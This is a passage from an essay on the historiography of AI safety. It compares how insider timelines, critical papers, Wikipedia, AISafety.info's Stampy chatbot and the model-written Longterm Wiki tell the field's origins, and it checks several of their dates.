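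All three writers were insiders who had worked on risks from AI, and their chapter is in a book by people associated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The sceptic in their first era, the astronomer Martin Rees, compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, but he later co-founded that centre.

They do take objections seriously. They reduce the case for danger, as it stood in 2014, to a few premises: that progress in AI will come in a sudden jump, that the result will be a single agent with goals, and that almost any goals would lead it to gather resources and resist control. Then they present critics of each premise. Drexler proposed that advanced AI might arrive as a large set of limited services instead of one general agent. Ben Garfinkel objected to inferring what people will build from what most possible designs would do. He pointed out that most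 combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, yet engineers build aeroplanes that fly with all of them closed.

In each case Burden and colleagues conclude that the argument doesn't need the premise or that the premise remains plausible, and they think the scrutiny has strengthened the argument. That may be right, but most of these critics also came from within the community. Drexler, for example, wrote his report at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Burden and colleagues do borrow the phrase "stochastic parrots" from a 2021 paper Timnit Gebru co-wrote on the harms of large language models, but only to describe what the models can't do.

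The chapter's notes don't fit well with the "academic discipline" of its title. The part on objections cites seven Alignment Forum posts, several personal websites, a podcast and some reports, but hardly any journal articles. There was good reason to cite these sources, since that is where people had the arguments, and a discipline can begin outside journals. But showing that one exists would have required evidence about university positions, degrees or peer review. The chapter instead ends with an appeal to readers to "redouble our efforts". It is best read as an insider's history that is more generous to critics than most.

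### Forums and prizes as evidence

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, some of them at Princeton, focused more on how a community came to share the arguments in such posts than on whether the arguments were right. They studied the people drawn together since the early 2000s by effective altruism, concern about existential risk and plans for making AI safe. They call these people an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

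"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" traces the origins of the AI safety community's main ideas, then examines four activities through which members develop these ideas and pass them on: community-building through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It introduces the result with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, decides on a career in AI risk and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the same community is influencing governments and the press.

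Ahmed and colleagues find that these activities reinforce one another, and that members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they can keep contributing to the debate about AI. They also give funding a large role in their account. The FTX Future Fund, set up with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, paid for organisations, research and media in 2022 and then collapsed, but the community survived.

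Much of the material in the courses and wikis supports this picture, including the many local copies of Richard Ngo's reading list. But mutual reinforcement is common in academic life. Particle physicists also train one another's students, referee one another's papers and award one another prizes. Although a study of this kind can't show that a belief is false, it can show that the people who hold it may not have reached it independently, which is useful to anyone tempted to treat agreement within the field as strong evidence.

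Somebody posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, and the post drew three comments. One reader found the text hard to follow and couldn't identify its main point, the poster replied that it was someone else's paper, and the third comment was about formatting abstracts. None discussed whether the description was accurate.

Others have accepted part of the analysis. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw signs of the community's influence in a policy roadmap from a group of American senators, which had a section on safeguards against AI risks, but he was unsure how much difference the community was making. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a later article in the AI publication Transformer, weighs what researchers gained and lost by building an intellectual world of their own. They escaped academia's "baggage" and perhaps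 gave up some of its strengths. Ahmed and colleagues' approach can easily miss this trade-off, which arose because universities had shown little interest in these questions when the community formed.

### Eugenics and transhumanism

A second paper from April 2024 begins much earlier, with Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres arguing that the movement to build artificial general intelligence has its moral roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Torres is a philosopher who had earlier written about existential risk from inside the field. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping bodies of thought: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a leading moral priority.

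The two papers are separate works from one editorial project, a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, starts from the question of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. It counts the founding of the Singularity Institute as part of the effort to build AGI, which is accurate for the institute's first years. Gebru and Torres argue that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes have persisted in the movement, that its systems harm marginalised people, and that its members talk of "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can work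 out safety procedures.

Some of the links are easy to document. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Robin Hanson all took part in the extropians mailing list. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes the field's early years as closely tied to transhumanism and connected with "techno-utopianism", so critics and insiders agree about that period. But Timelines Wiki dates the start of the separation from transhumanism to 2013, whereas Gebru and Torres see the same outlook in the present.

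These histories also include evidence that the insider resources leave out. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he sent to the extropians list in 1996, three years after Muehlhauser's timeline stops. The email shows that a history of this circle based only on its arguments about AI omits other things its members were saying to each other, though one man's message doesn't establish what thousands of people believe today.

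The argument is weakest when it infers present attitudes from ancestry. People can inherit an idea and drop the prejudice that came with it, so a claim that the prejudice survived needs recent evidence as well as a history of the idea. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes the seven as a loosely connected set of beliefs and questions whether the label is informative. The objection is a good one for AI safety in particular, because since 2024 MIRI has wanted governments to halt progress towards the machines that some others in the "bundle" are racing to build. A label that covers both sides does little to explain why they now disagree, though it can describe where they met.

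### Control, accidents and unfairness

Historians who care more about machines than about any community could begin with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines that Wiener established in 1948. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025), a mathematical paper on machine learning, has a short historical appendix that starts with cybernetics and then moves to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, usually considered the birthplace of AI. It quotes a claim that the champions of symbolic AI gained control of national funding by the mid-1960s and "ruthlessly defunded" their rivals. AI researchers then concentrated on recognising patterns in fixed data, rather than on the cybernetic problem of how a system stays stable while it and the world act on each other.

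A history of AI safety of this kind would cover how researchers came to neglect the study of control, rather than who first feared losing control. But the appendix was written for a different purpose, and the judgement "ruthlessly" would need support from funding records.

*The history of digital ethics* (2025) covers events that none of the insider timelines include. In 1968 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker predicted that computers would transform life within decades, asked how individuals could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers", and called for a Hippocratic oath for scientists. Soon afterwards he became founding director of a Max Planck Institute for research into life in a scientific and technical world, which the philosopher Jürgen Habermas joined as co-director in 1971. In 1969 American computer scientists formed a special interest group on computers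 and society.

These dates complicate Muehlhauser's remark that nobody took up Good's 1970 proposal for an association until 1991 or 2000. Muehlhauser was not wrong, because Good wanted people to discuss superintelligent machines and Weizsäcker's institute had a much wider subject. But publicly funded research on the dangers of computing was under way in Germany at about the time Good made his proposal, and a compiler who read only English sources on superintelligence would not learn of it.

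A history of AI safety could start with safety engineering and accidents that hurt real people. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, partly because of faults in its software. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who investigated the accidents, argued in *Safeware* (1995) that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers, and that checking the parts can't guarantee it. Dan Hendrycks's textbook draws on this tradition. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) leaves room for it by attributing AI safety to both old worries about a technological singularity and the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure. According to the same paper, the field then had workshops at the big AI conferences but no conference of its own.

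The last alternative is to start with research on fairness and other present harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the Safety Conception, which counts all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety. On this view, bias, misinformation and privacy are continuous with the topics that people have treated as central, and researchers should judge each project on its merits. Someone compiling a history on this basis might start in 1988, when Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that a London medical school had discriminated against women and ethnic minorities by using a program that screened applications. The program copied the decisions of earlier human selectors, as its author had designed it to do.

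That would make a good opening, because the program met its specification and still did harm. But the philosophical argument does not show that work on one problem influenced work on the other, since two problems can belong together by any sensible definition even if the people working on them never read each other. A historian who began with machine ethics would likewise have to establish whether its scholars influenced the later field or only worked alongside it.

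### Wikipedia's version

Wikipedia's article on AI safety begins its history in 1949, when Wiener warned that every degree of independence people give a machine is a degree of possible defiance. It then lists a 1988 book by Blay Whitby on responsible AI, a study that the main American association of AI researchers ran in 2008 and 2009, Roman Yampolskiy's 2011 phrase "AI safety engineering", and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The history section omits Turing, Good, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, who are central to the versions told by insiders.

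The editors open with a quotation from an essay by Wiener to support the statement that serious discussion of AI risk began at the start of the computer age. Wiener wrote the essay for the *New York Times* in 1949, but it lay in an archive until the newspaper published extracts in 2013. The quotation is excellent evidence of what Wiener thought, but it does not show that anyone discussed the essay.

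The article on AI alignment also begins its background with Wiener, but with his 1960 article in *Science*. Its editors write that he "described the AI alignment problem", a plain case of reading a later term back into earlier work. In May 2023 a reader asked on Wikipedia's *Talk:AI alignment* where the word "alignment" came from, since most of the ideas were older. Another user answered that it was short for "value alignment", a term the computer scientist Stuart Russell had coined by November 2014. The sentence about Wiener was still in the article in 2026.

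Alignment researchers wrote much of that article. In August 2020 a user called SoerenMind offered to write it, disclosing that they belonged to a machine learning group at Oxford and had experience in four AI safety labs. Other editors agreed, and SoerenMind posted drafts for comment before making large changes in 2021 and 2022. One editor suggested that most of the old article on "friendly artificial intelligence" could go into a history section. *Wikipedia as an introduction to the alignment problem*, a LessWrong post by the lead writer, lists Ngo and two people from the Center for AI Safety among the other contributors. About 20,000 people had read the article in the month before the post, though most Wikipedia readers spend less than a minute on a page.

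The man who chose the readings for the most widely copied course also helped write the Wikipedia article that newcomers are likely to find first. Wikipedia encourages experts to contribute if they avoid promoting their own work, and this group was open about what it was doing. Commenters on the LessWrong post were more partisan. One said the articles on Bostrom and effective altruism had been "vandalized" to turn newcomers against them, and another thought the first probably meant the critical passages about Bostrom's email and FTX. A commenter on *Mech interp wiki page and why you should edit Wikipedia* warned that insiders who try to improve their field's image on Wikipedia could break its conflict-of-interest rules and make matters worse.

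Wikipedia's sourcing rules limit what insiders can do. Editors generally reject forum posts because nobody reviews them before publication. In February 2021 the editor David Gerard complained on the alignment article's talk page that its many preprints made it look "puffed-up". SoerenMind removed many of them, along with the claims that depended on them, and kept others that a second source supported. The preprints SoerenMind defended included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which was never published in a journal.

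A dispute in June 2025 shows how widely the rule can apply. "Inner alignment" means getting an AI system to adopt the goal that its makers trained it on, and the term spread through the Alignment Forum. According to Wikipedia's *Articles for deletion/Inner alignment* (2025), an editor called Elestrophe proposed deleting the article because its sources were forums, blogs and LinkedIn. Supporters replaced these with academic publications, which Elestrophe then read. One used "inner" and "outer" alignment for two stages of training a language model, which is a different idea. Another mentioned the term in a single sentence, though it was the source for two paragraphs, and a third mentioned it only in a footnote. The most relevant paper restated a mathematical result from the early 1950s. A later copy of Wikipedia's *Inner alignment* lists that paper twice in its references.

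The rule helped here by exposing how little the academic literature supported the text, but it also makes for poor history. A forum post from 2019 is the best evidence of what people on the forum meant by "inner alignment" that year, even though it is weak evidence that inner alignment is a serious danger. Editors who must replace it with a journal article from 2024 lose the original date and author, and sometimes the original meaning. Wikipedia allows some self-published work by recognised experts, and one editor was willing to use a DeepMind team's paper for uncontroversial information, but not for the team's claims about its own method.

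### One article in many places

Wiener's 1960 article has a different place in almost every account. Four more texts are worth adding to the comparison. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the large-scale risks of AI and begins with a short history. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) is a technical survey. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* is a critical essay that discusses the study by Ahmed and colleagues. Longterm Wiki is a reference site written largely by language models.

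| Account | Wiener's place |
|---|---|
| Muehlhauser's timeline, 2012 | Absent, except in a comment |
| *Timeline of AI safety* | A row for 1960 |
| Burden and colleagues | Absent |
| *TASRA* | A scientist who, like Turing, gave a warning after the novelists |
| *Large Language Model Safety* | A pioneer alongside Yudkowsky, with no text named |
| *The history of digital ethics* | A critic of technology after the atomic bomb, known for his books |
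| Wikipedia on AI alignment | The person who described the field's problem |
| Wikipedia on AI safety | The opening quotation, from 1949 |
| Tech Policy Press | A source of the idea that capable machines will come to dominate |
| Longterm Wiki | A prophet whom people ignored |

Wiener's article can support several of these. It discusses programs that learn to play games better than their programmers, machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene, and scientists' responsibilities to the public. The sentence that most people now quote, on making sure that the purpose in the machine is the one we really want, is a small part of the article. Russell probably did a lot to make that sentence famous. He quoted Wiener in 2016 with Allan Dafoe and again in *TASRA* with Andrew Critch, and he gave the field the word "alignment", which Wikipedia's editors apply to the sentence.

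Tech Policy Press also leaves out evidence of what Wiener had read. It quotes his warning that "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer", but an ellipsis shortly before those words omits his description of this as the catastrophe foreseen by Butler. Together with the reference to Butler that Muehlhauser cut from Turing's lecture, this phrase documents a link from Butler to both men.

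*Large Language Model Safety* groups Wiener and Yudkowsky together as pioneers whom most researchers disregarded, though Wiener died in 1964 and Yudkowsky was born in 1979. The survey also credits Bostrom and Russell with the first systematic study of the risks, but the two works it cites for this are by Yudkowsky.

Longterm Wiki goes furthest in reading later ideas into earlier work. It credits Wiener with anticipating "mesa-optimization", a 2019 term for a trained system that has acquired an objective of its own. Under a heading on why people ignored him, it lists primitive technology, military demand for automation and commercial pressure, but it names no one who dismissed him for these reasons. Not everyone ignored him, since Arthur Samuel wrote a refutation.

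## AISafety.info and wikis written by language models, 2020 to 2026

The owner of Longterm Wiki leaves the writing to language models, one of which recast Norbert Wiener as an ignored prophet. AISafety.info, an older question-and-answer site, relies mainly on people and uses a language model for questions they haven't answered. Even a quick explanation on either site depends on earlier accounts of the field, and a language model can repeat those accounts much faster than a person can check them.

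### From YouTube comments to 280 answers

Rob Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety, and viewers leave questions under them. Around 2020, Miles and volunteers on his Discord chat server built a bot called Stampy. The bot copied the questions into the chat, where members could write a reply for it to post under the video. Stampy is named after an imaginary AI in one of Miles's examples, which will do anything to collect more stamps.

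The volunteers kept the questions and began building a permanent collection of answers. In October 2023 the team behind AISafety.info invited readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum to try the site, which had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. The team called this a soft launch because Miles planned to send his much larger YouTube audience there later.

Paid editors had done much of the work to prepare the site. The team had run two three-month "distillation fellowships", in which a few editors improved answers and added new ones. Volunteers built the website, and the team was still looking for someone to lead a redesign. Its plans depended on money and volunteers' time, as with nearly every wiki in this history. One reader asked how many people used the site each day, and had imagined a guided questionnaire that would lead people through the points of debate, rather than articles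 or an open-ended chatbot.

The team first asked experts to suggest questions and answers in their own specialities. This was a sensible way to find mistakes in an answer about, say, interpretability, but the team posted the request on two forums where few historians or machine ethicists would see it.

### Questions without dates

AISafety.info's team wanted the site to introduce the basic ideas, answer people's objections and help those who were persuaded find useful work. Taken in order, these aims describe a visitor's path into AI safety rather than the field's history, so they don't require dates or founders. For example, an editor can correctly explain why a dangerous AI might be difficult to switch off without mentioning that I. J. Good discussed the off switch in 1970.

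The format also changes how critics appear. In a history, Arthur Samuel is an engineer who answered Wiener in 1960, with reasons that made sense to a builder of early learning programs. A list of questions turns his view that machines have no will of their own into an objection a beginner might raise, and the editors have the last word. That is fair if their reply is good, but it hides that informed people once held the view, and when.

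Beginners ask historical questions, sometimes without meaning to. In 2022, in a forum discussion open to any question about AI safety, one participant asked where alignment researchers had gotten their "faith" that the hard part was aligning an AI with anybody at all. The researchers seemed to think that once this was solved, aligning an AI with billions of people who disagree would be comparatively easy.

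Several people defended the belief on its merits, for example by pointing out that even one person has conflicting wishes. Another gave a partly historical answer, who thought researchers held the belief sincerely but also found it useful because it kept them from quarrelling about politics. As evidence he quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky had forbidden members of his mailing list to argue about what an AI built on that proposal would decide unless they donated to the Singularity Institute, at a rate of $10 for 48 hours of argument.

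The rule was partly a joke, and it doesn't show that the belief is wrong. But it suggested to the questioner that the field's founders had set some questions aside on purpose, which a definition of alignment would not have done. An FAQ editor could add such an origin in two sentences.

### How Stampy finds an answer

AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains how the site answers visitors' questions. If a person has already written an answer, the site shows it. Otherwise the software searches a curated dataset of articles, blog posts and similar texts for relevant passages. It places them in the language model's context window, the text the model can read while it writes, and instructs the model to summarise them. The visitor sees the summary and links to the sources. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

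Searches of this kind usually compare meanings as well as words. The software converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This way, a search for "rogue AI" can return a passage about machines taking control, even if the two share no words. The model then reads only the few highest-ranked passages.

The team publishes its collection as the Alignment Research Dataset. In 2023 it included posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, Yudkowsky's encyclopedia Arbital, MIRI's website, the blogs of AI companies and individual researchers, the readings for Richard Ngo's course, and many research papers. The collection is useful for learning what alignment researchers think, but answers drawn from it about how the field began will mostly summarize what insiders have written.

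Such a summary could be good. Luke Muehlhauser posted his timeline on LessWrong, and a passage from it would take the answer back to 1863. Samuel's article could reach the visitor only if someone had added it to the collection or discussed it in a text already there. The curators were collecting material on alignment and probably never thought of themselves as choosing a history, but their rule for including documents also determines which events can appear in an answer about the past.

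The search may also rank later summaries above original texts. The question "Who first described an intelligence explosion?" closely resembles a sentence by a later writer who had asked the same thing, while Good's 1959 lecture contains no sentence about who was first. The record kept by Arthur Danto's Ideal Chronicler, who describes events as they happen without knowing the future, would also rank poorly, because answering the question requires hindsight.

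AISafety.info's team warns that the chatbot will sometimes make things up, and advises visitors to check the sources. Checking catches a quotation the chatbot invented or a date it got wrong, but works less well when several sources share a mistake. Suppose the software retrieves five passages that all date the intelligence explosion to Good's 1965 article. The chatbot can cite all five, and each will support the answer, even if all five rely on a single writer who didn't know about the lecture. Wikipedia's editors had the same trouble when they cited the Singularity Institute for Vernor Vinge's comparison with black holes. A chatbot can gather five such citations in a few seconds, which makes the mistake look more convincing than a single citation would.

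### A few dollars a page

Longterm Wiki has no human writers. Its founder, Ozzie Gooen, also founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that makes software for estimates and forecasts. He started the wiki as something between an official project and a personal one, and relies heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to produce the pages. He wanted them to represent roughly the median view of effective altruists who care about the long-term future. He also warned readers that a percentage or grade without a citation might well be Claude's guess.

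Gooen puts the cost of a basic page written by a language model at about $3 to $6, and a better one at perhaps $10 to $30. At $30 each, a hundred pages would cost $3,000. In 2012 Muehlhauser estimated $462,000 for an encyclopedia of AI risk and listed more than a hundred possible articles. The comparison favors the language model, because Muehlhauser's budget included experts who would revise their articles and answer criticism. Still, the cost of writing no longer explains why the field lacks an encyclopedia. Finding someone who knows the subject and will read the pages carefully is still expensive.

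Representing a community's median view is a particular problem for history. A median forecast may be more accurate than most members' own forecasts, but a median account of the past doesn't improve in the same way, because most members learned it from the same few posts and courses. A model that represents the median view will probably reproduce the community's usual account of its own history.

### The "MIRI Era"

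An early version of the wiki's *History of AI Safety* begins with Alan Turing's 1950 paper and lists "five distinct eras", but the fifth is a reading list called "Key Publications". The "MIRI Era" runs from 2000 to 2015 and overlaps by three years with the "Deep Learning Revolution", which starts in 2012. Further down, the page divides the same history into four "phases" with different dates.

| Account | Breaks after 1950 |
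|---|---|
| *Timeline of AI safety* | 2000, 2013, November 2022 |
| Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone's chapter | 2000, 2014 |
| *History of AI Safety*, eras | 2000, 2012 to 2015, 2020 |
| *History of AI Safety*, phases | 2000, 2012, 2020 |

These accounts agree on only one break, in 2000, when Yudkowsky and his co-founders started the Singularity Institute. This agreement shows how firmly standard the second of the three beginnings has become, the one that makes AI safety the history of a small community. It doesn't prove that the model copied anyone, since a person who knew the field could easily make the same choice.

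The Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 makes that year a reasonable place for a break, but the name "MIRI Era" is harder to defend. MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for about thirteen of the era's fifteen years, and its busiest and richest years came later. In June 2015 Nate Soares told readers of the EA Forum that he had become executive director the week before, and described the institute's work on technical problems of long-term safety. Most of its large donations arrived after that, including $15.6 million in 2021. If "MIRI Era" means the time when MIRI was nearly alone in the field, the page should explain this and mention Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which opened in 2005.

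The page also lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Robin Hanson as the three key figures of the phase from 2000 to 2012. Muehlhauser chose the same three for his 2012 narrative and apologized for giving Yudkowsky extra space. The model may not have used his post, since many later writers grouped these men together, but readers can't tell from the page that someone once made this choice and had doubts about it.

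Every event in the tables has a "significance", usually a short phrase. This format can't show that an event's importance is uncertain, or that it mattered differently to different people. AlphaGo's victory in 2016, for example, is listed as "AI capabilities shock the world". The model-written lessons below the tables are that early voices were "correct but premature", that safety research always has to catch up, and that the time to act is limited. The page ends with the question of whether people will remember the 2020s as the decade that solved AI safety or "the decade we ran out of time".

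Hayden White would have recognised the change from a list to a story with a moral. The lessons also fit the evidence poorly. One is that each generation underestimates how fast AI will progress, but Bostrom had noted that early forecasters of human-level AI were often too optimistic. The page also has a row for the "AI winter", when funding fell sharply. According to the page, people in the 2000s expected human-level AI in 50 to 100 years, but Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which its timeline lists under 2005, predicted it for 2029.

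### Checking the dates

Several rows are wrong or misleading, and ordinary public records are enough to correct them.

| *History of AI Safety* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2000: "First organization dedicated to AI safety" | The founders set out to build a superhuman AI and turned to safety around 2003 |
| 2014: Elon Musk and others give money to the Future of Life Institute | Musk announced his $10 million gift in January 2015 |
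| 2015: OpenAI founded with "safety in charter" | OpenAI published its charter in 2018 |
| 2017: the Amodei siblings leave OpenAI and begin planning Anthropic | They left at the end of 2020 |
| 2023: EU AI Act passed | Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023; Parliament and governments adopted the law in 2024 |

The most serious mistake is dating Dario and Daniela Amodei's departure from OpenAI to 2017. That date would mean they had no part in setting up a company that could take investors' money in 2019, or in releasing GPT-3 in 2020. In fact, Dario Amodei was a senior research leader throughout and co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. A reader who trusts the page will misjudge how long safety-minded researchers stayed at OpenAI and what they built there.

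The model could have avoided this error by consulting the older timelines, where Issa Rice and Vipul Naik correctly date the departures to the end of 2020. The page does avoid the LessWrong wiki's mistake about Vinge and correctly lists his essay under 1993. The omissions are more persistent. The page leaves out Turing's 1951 lecture on machine takeover, as did the LessWrong wiki, Timelines Wiki and Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone's chapter. Good appears only under 1965. Comparing many texts can help a model get a date right, but it won't recover something that nearly all of them omit.

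The claim about the founding in 2000 is older still, since much the same claim appeared on the LessWrong wiki in 2012. MIRI's chief executive corrected it in 2024, early enough for a page that covers events of that year to include the correction.

The page says, without citing sources, that the field had about 100 researchers in 2010 and 500 to 1,000 in 2020. Yet in 2017 Rice kept hearing that there were about sixty, a number that also had no list to support it. Either estimate could be right for some definition of a researcher, but readers can't choose between them without a definition or a source, and Gooen's warning about Claude's guesses applies.

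Anthropic's model also had a possible conflict of interest, since it was writing a history that includes Anthropic. The page calls Anthropic "safety-focused", and Anthropic is the only AI company whose absence is discussed in a passage on how history might have gone differently. This is slight evidence of favouritism, but the page also describes DeepMind and OpenAI favourably, and people in the field commonly call Anthropic safety-focused.

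### Scores and source checks

Longterm Wiki publishes ratings of its own pages, which few human-written wikis do. Its record for *The MIRI Era*, last updated on 24 December 2025, rates the page 31 for quality and 28 for importance. The record's machine-written summary begins by describing the page as a "comprehensive chronological account", so a reader who sees the summary without the score will get the wrong impression of the page.

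The record also has empty fields for "tractability" and "neglectedness". Effective altruists use these two criteria, along with importance, to decide which problems deserve money. It is hard to see what a tractability score would mean for the years 2000 to 2015.

Longterm Wiki's page about MIRI lists related entries with their scores, including 52 out of 100 for Naik's Donations List Website and 45 for Timelines Wiki. These scores rate Longterm Wiki's own pages about the two projects, but a hurried reader could mistake them for ratings of the projects themselves. The short description of Timelines Wiki inaccurately presents it as a collection of histories of AI safety and effective altruist organisations, when it also covers global health, technology companies and much else. The model or its sources seem to have described only the part that interests Longterm Wiki's readers.

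A low score is an honest warning about a whole page, but readers can't tell from it which row to distrust. For single facts, the wiki has source checks, in which a model compares a claim with a source and gives a verdict. In a March 2026 check on Longterm Wiki's *QURI (Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute)*, Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, confirmed with 95 per cent confidence that Gooen founded QURI, based on one source.

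The verdict is right, since Gooen has written that he started QURI in 2019, but the reasoning is poor. According to the model's explanation, the source names Gooen as the founder of Guesstimate, an earlier piece of software, and states only that QURI was "officially formed" in 2019. The model inferred that because Gooen founded the precursor, he must also have founded QURI. The LessWrong wiki's writers made the same kind of inference about John von Neumann and Good in 2012, and nobody has shown that they were right. A strict checker would have marked the claim about QURI as probable and looked for a second source. Checks by a model are still useful because they are inexpensive and come with an explanation anyone can read, whereas a human editor's reasons for leaving a sentence alone are usually not available.

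### Other machines, other outlines

There is little published evidence on whether general chatbots give the same history of AI safety. A fairly easy test would be to ask several chatbots one neutral question many times, with and without web search, and record the earliest event, the periods and the names in each answer. Comparing the two sets of answers would help separate what the models learned in training from what they looked up. The wording would matter, since "When did people first fear intelligent machines?" would probably bring up Samuel Butler, while "When did AI safety become a research field?" would probably bring up *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

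Other machine-written encyclopedias may not start the history of AI safety where Longterm Wiki does. Elon Musk's company xAI opened Grokipedia, written by its Grok models, in October 2025, and many of its first articles were close copies of Wikipedia's. A copy of Wikipedia's article on AI safety would start with Wiener in 1949 and leave the Singularity Institute out of the history section. The source a model uses can therefore determine where its history starts, just as Wikipedia's rules on sources have helped determine where human editors start theirs.

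Copying can also go through several stages. Gooen suggested that people might read his wiki by asking another language model to summarise the parts they need, which would give them one model's summary of another's. Both summaries would probably keep the wrong year for the Amodeis, since a date is short and easy to copy, but either might omit a warning that the page is experimental.

Corrections depend on whether anyone continues to run the wiki. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), Gooen announced that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and that QURI would have no full-time staff. QURI has enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance. He named three products that would keep running and two that would close, but Longterm Wiki is in neither group.

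## What newcomers read and what they take from it

Showing that timelines, wikis and courses have given newcomers a standard history of AI safety would require evidence that newcomers read them, that readers repeat the account, and that it changes what they believe or work on. There is some evidence that newcomers read them, mostly from the people who run the courses. There is less evidence on whether readers repeat the account, and almost none on whether it has changed anyone's view of the field's history.

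### Students and visitors

BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in the organisation's first AI safety course in 2022, then 900 people trained for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and more than 10,000 for 2026. These figures include courses on governance and biosecurity, and "trained" could mean anything from attending one session to finishing a course. In a separate analysis of its 2022 alignment course, BlueDot Impact counted 342 participants, the number it had accepted.

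The yearly figures may be either new participants or running totals. Either way, at most about 1,300 people took a course in 2022 and 2023, when the alignment course's core list still included a few older texts. Most of BlueDot's students came later, after the course had dropped nearly all of those texts, so they can't have learned a standard history from the core readings.

BlueDot's figures also leave out people who take similar courses elsewhere. MIT AI Alignment runs an eight-week reading group in small sections, with a virtual version in the summer, and gives participants no work between meetings. Nobody seems to have added up the enrolments of such groups.

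Figures for websites are patchier. Around the time of AISafety.info's soft launch in 2023, its team reported on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, that it had had 15,000 unique visitors in the past 30 days. The team thought the number was weak evidence about the longer term. It is also weak evidence of reading, since it includes people who closed the page at once. In 2021, visitors spent an average of 77 seconds on an EA Forum wiki page, which is enough time to look up a term but hardly enough to absorb a history.

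No traffic figures seem to be public for Timelines Wiki or for LessWrong's wiki pages. The *Timeline of AI safety* has a list of places that mention it, and the only item is a 2017 tweet by Evan Sandhoefner. The audience may be much larger, since people read many pages without linking to them, but the list is no evidence of that.

Videos have a better documented audience. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated that people had watched Rob Miles's channel for 31.6 million minutes, or more than 500,000 hours, over about ten years. BlueDot's 10,000 students would each have to spend about 53 hours on their courses to match that. The estimate assumes that viewers watch a third of each video. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes videos, objected in the comments that this was too high for podcasts, since his own most popular ones averaged 12 per cent.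 But he said the figure for a good 12-minute video of his was about 40 per cent, so a third seems reasonable for most of Miles's work.

Abramovitch also asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. All of them mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Trazzi thought people remembered Miles because he was the earliest. Since the questions were about YouTubers, the answers can't show whether videos matter more than books or friends.

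### What people say brought them in

In 2023 staff at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They asked each person to name the four most important influences on their career, without offering a list. A member of the team published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

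| Influence | People who listed it, out of 329 |
|---|---|
| University groups | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 |
| LessWrong | 12 |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 |
| EA Forum | 11 |
| Online AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 |

The full results, which go down to five mentions, include no wiki, timeline, news outlet or YouTube channel. People may still have used wikis and timelines, because few would name a reference page among the four main influences on their career, even if they consulted it every week.

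The survey has other problems, most of which the post acknowledges. Coefficient Giving found some respondents through organisations that recruit and train people for this work. It also funds many of the programmes in the results, so respondents may have thought of those first. The answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022. The writer believes that more people have since come to AI safety without passing through effective altruism.

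The course's five mentions probably understate its reach, because a student could read the whole list and still answer "university group". Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, joined a reading group at Harvard that used the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. When the writer of the post asked him what had mattered most, he talked about the people in the group.

Other people told the writer about books. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research, got a copy of *Superintelligence* from someone in his first week of university in 2015. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, when he started at Harvard. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at 14 and found LessWrong through it. The writer chose these stories to support an argument for recruitment, so they show how people can enter the field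 but not how often each route works. In the first two, the book came through a personal contact, so it is hard to tell which had the influence.

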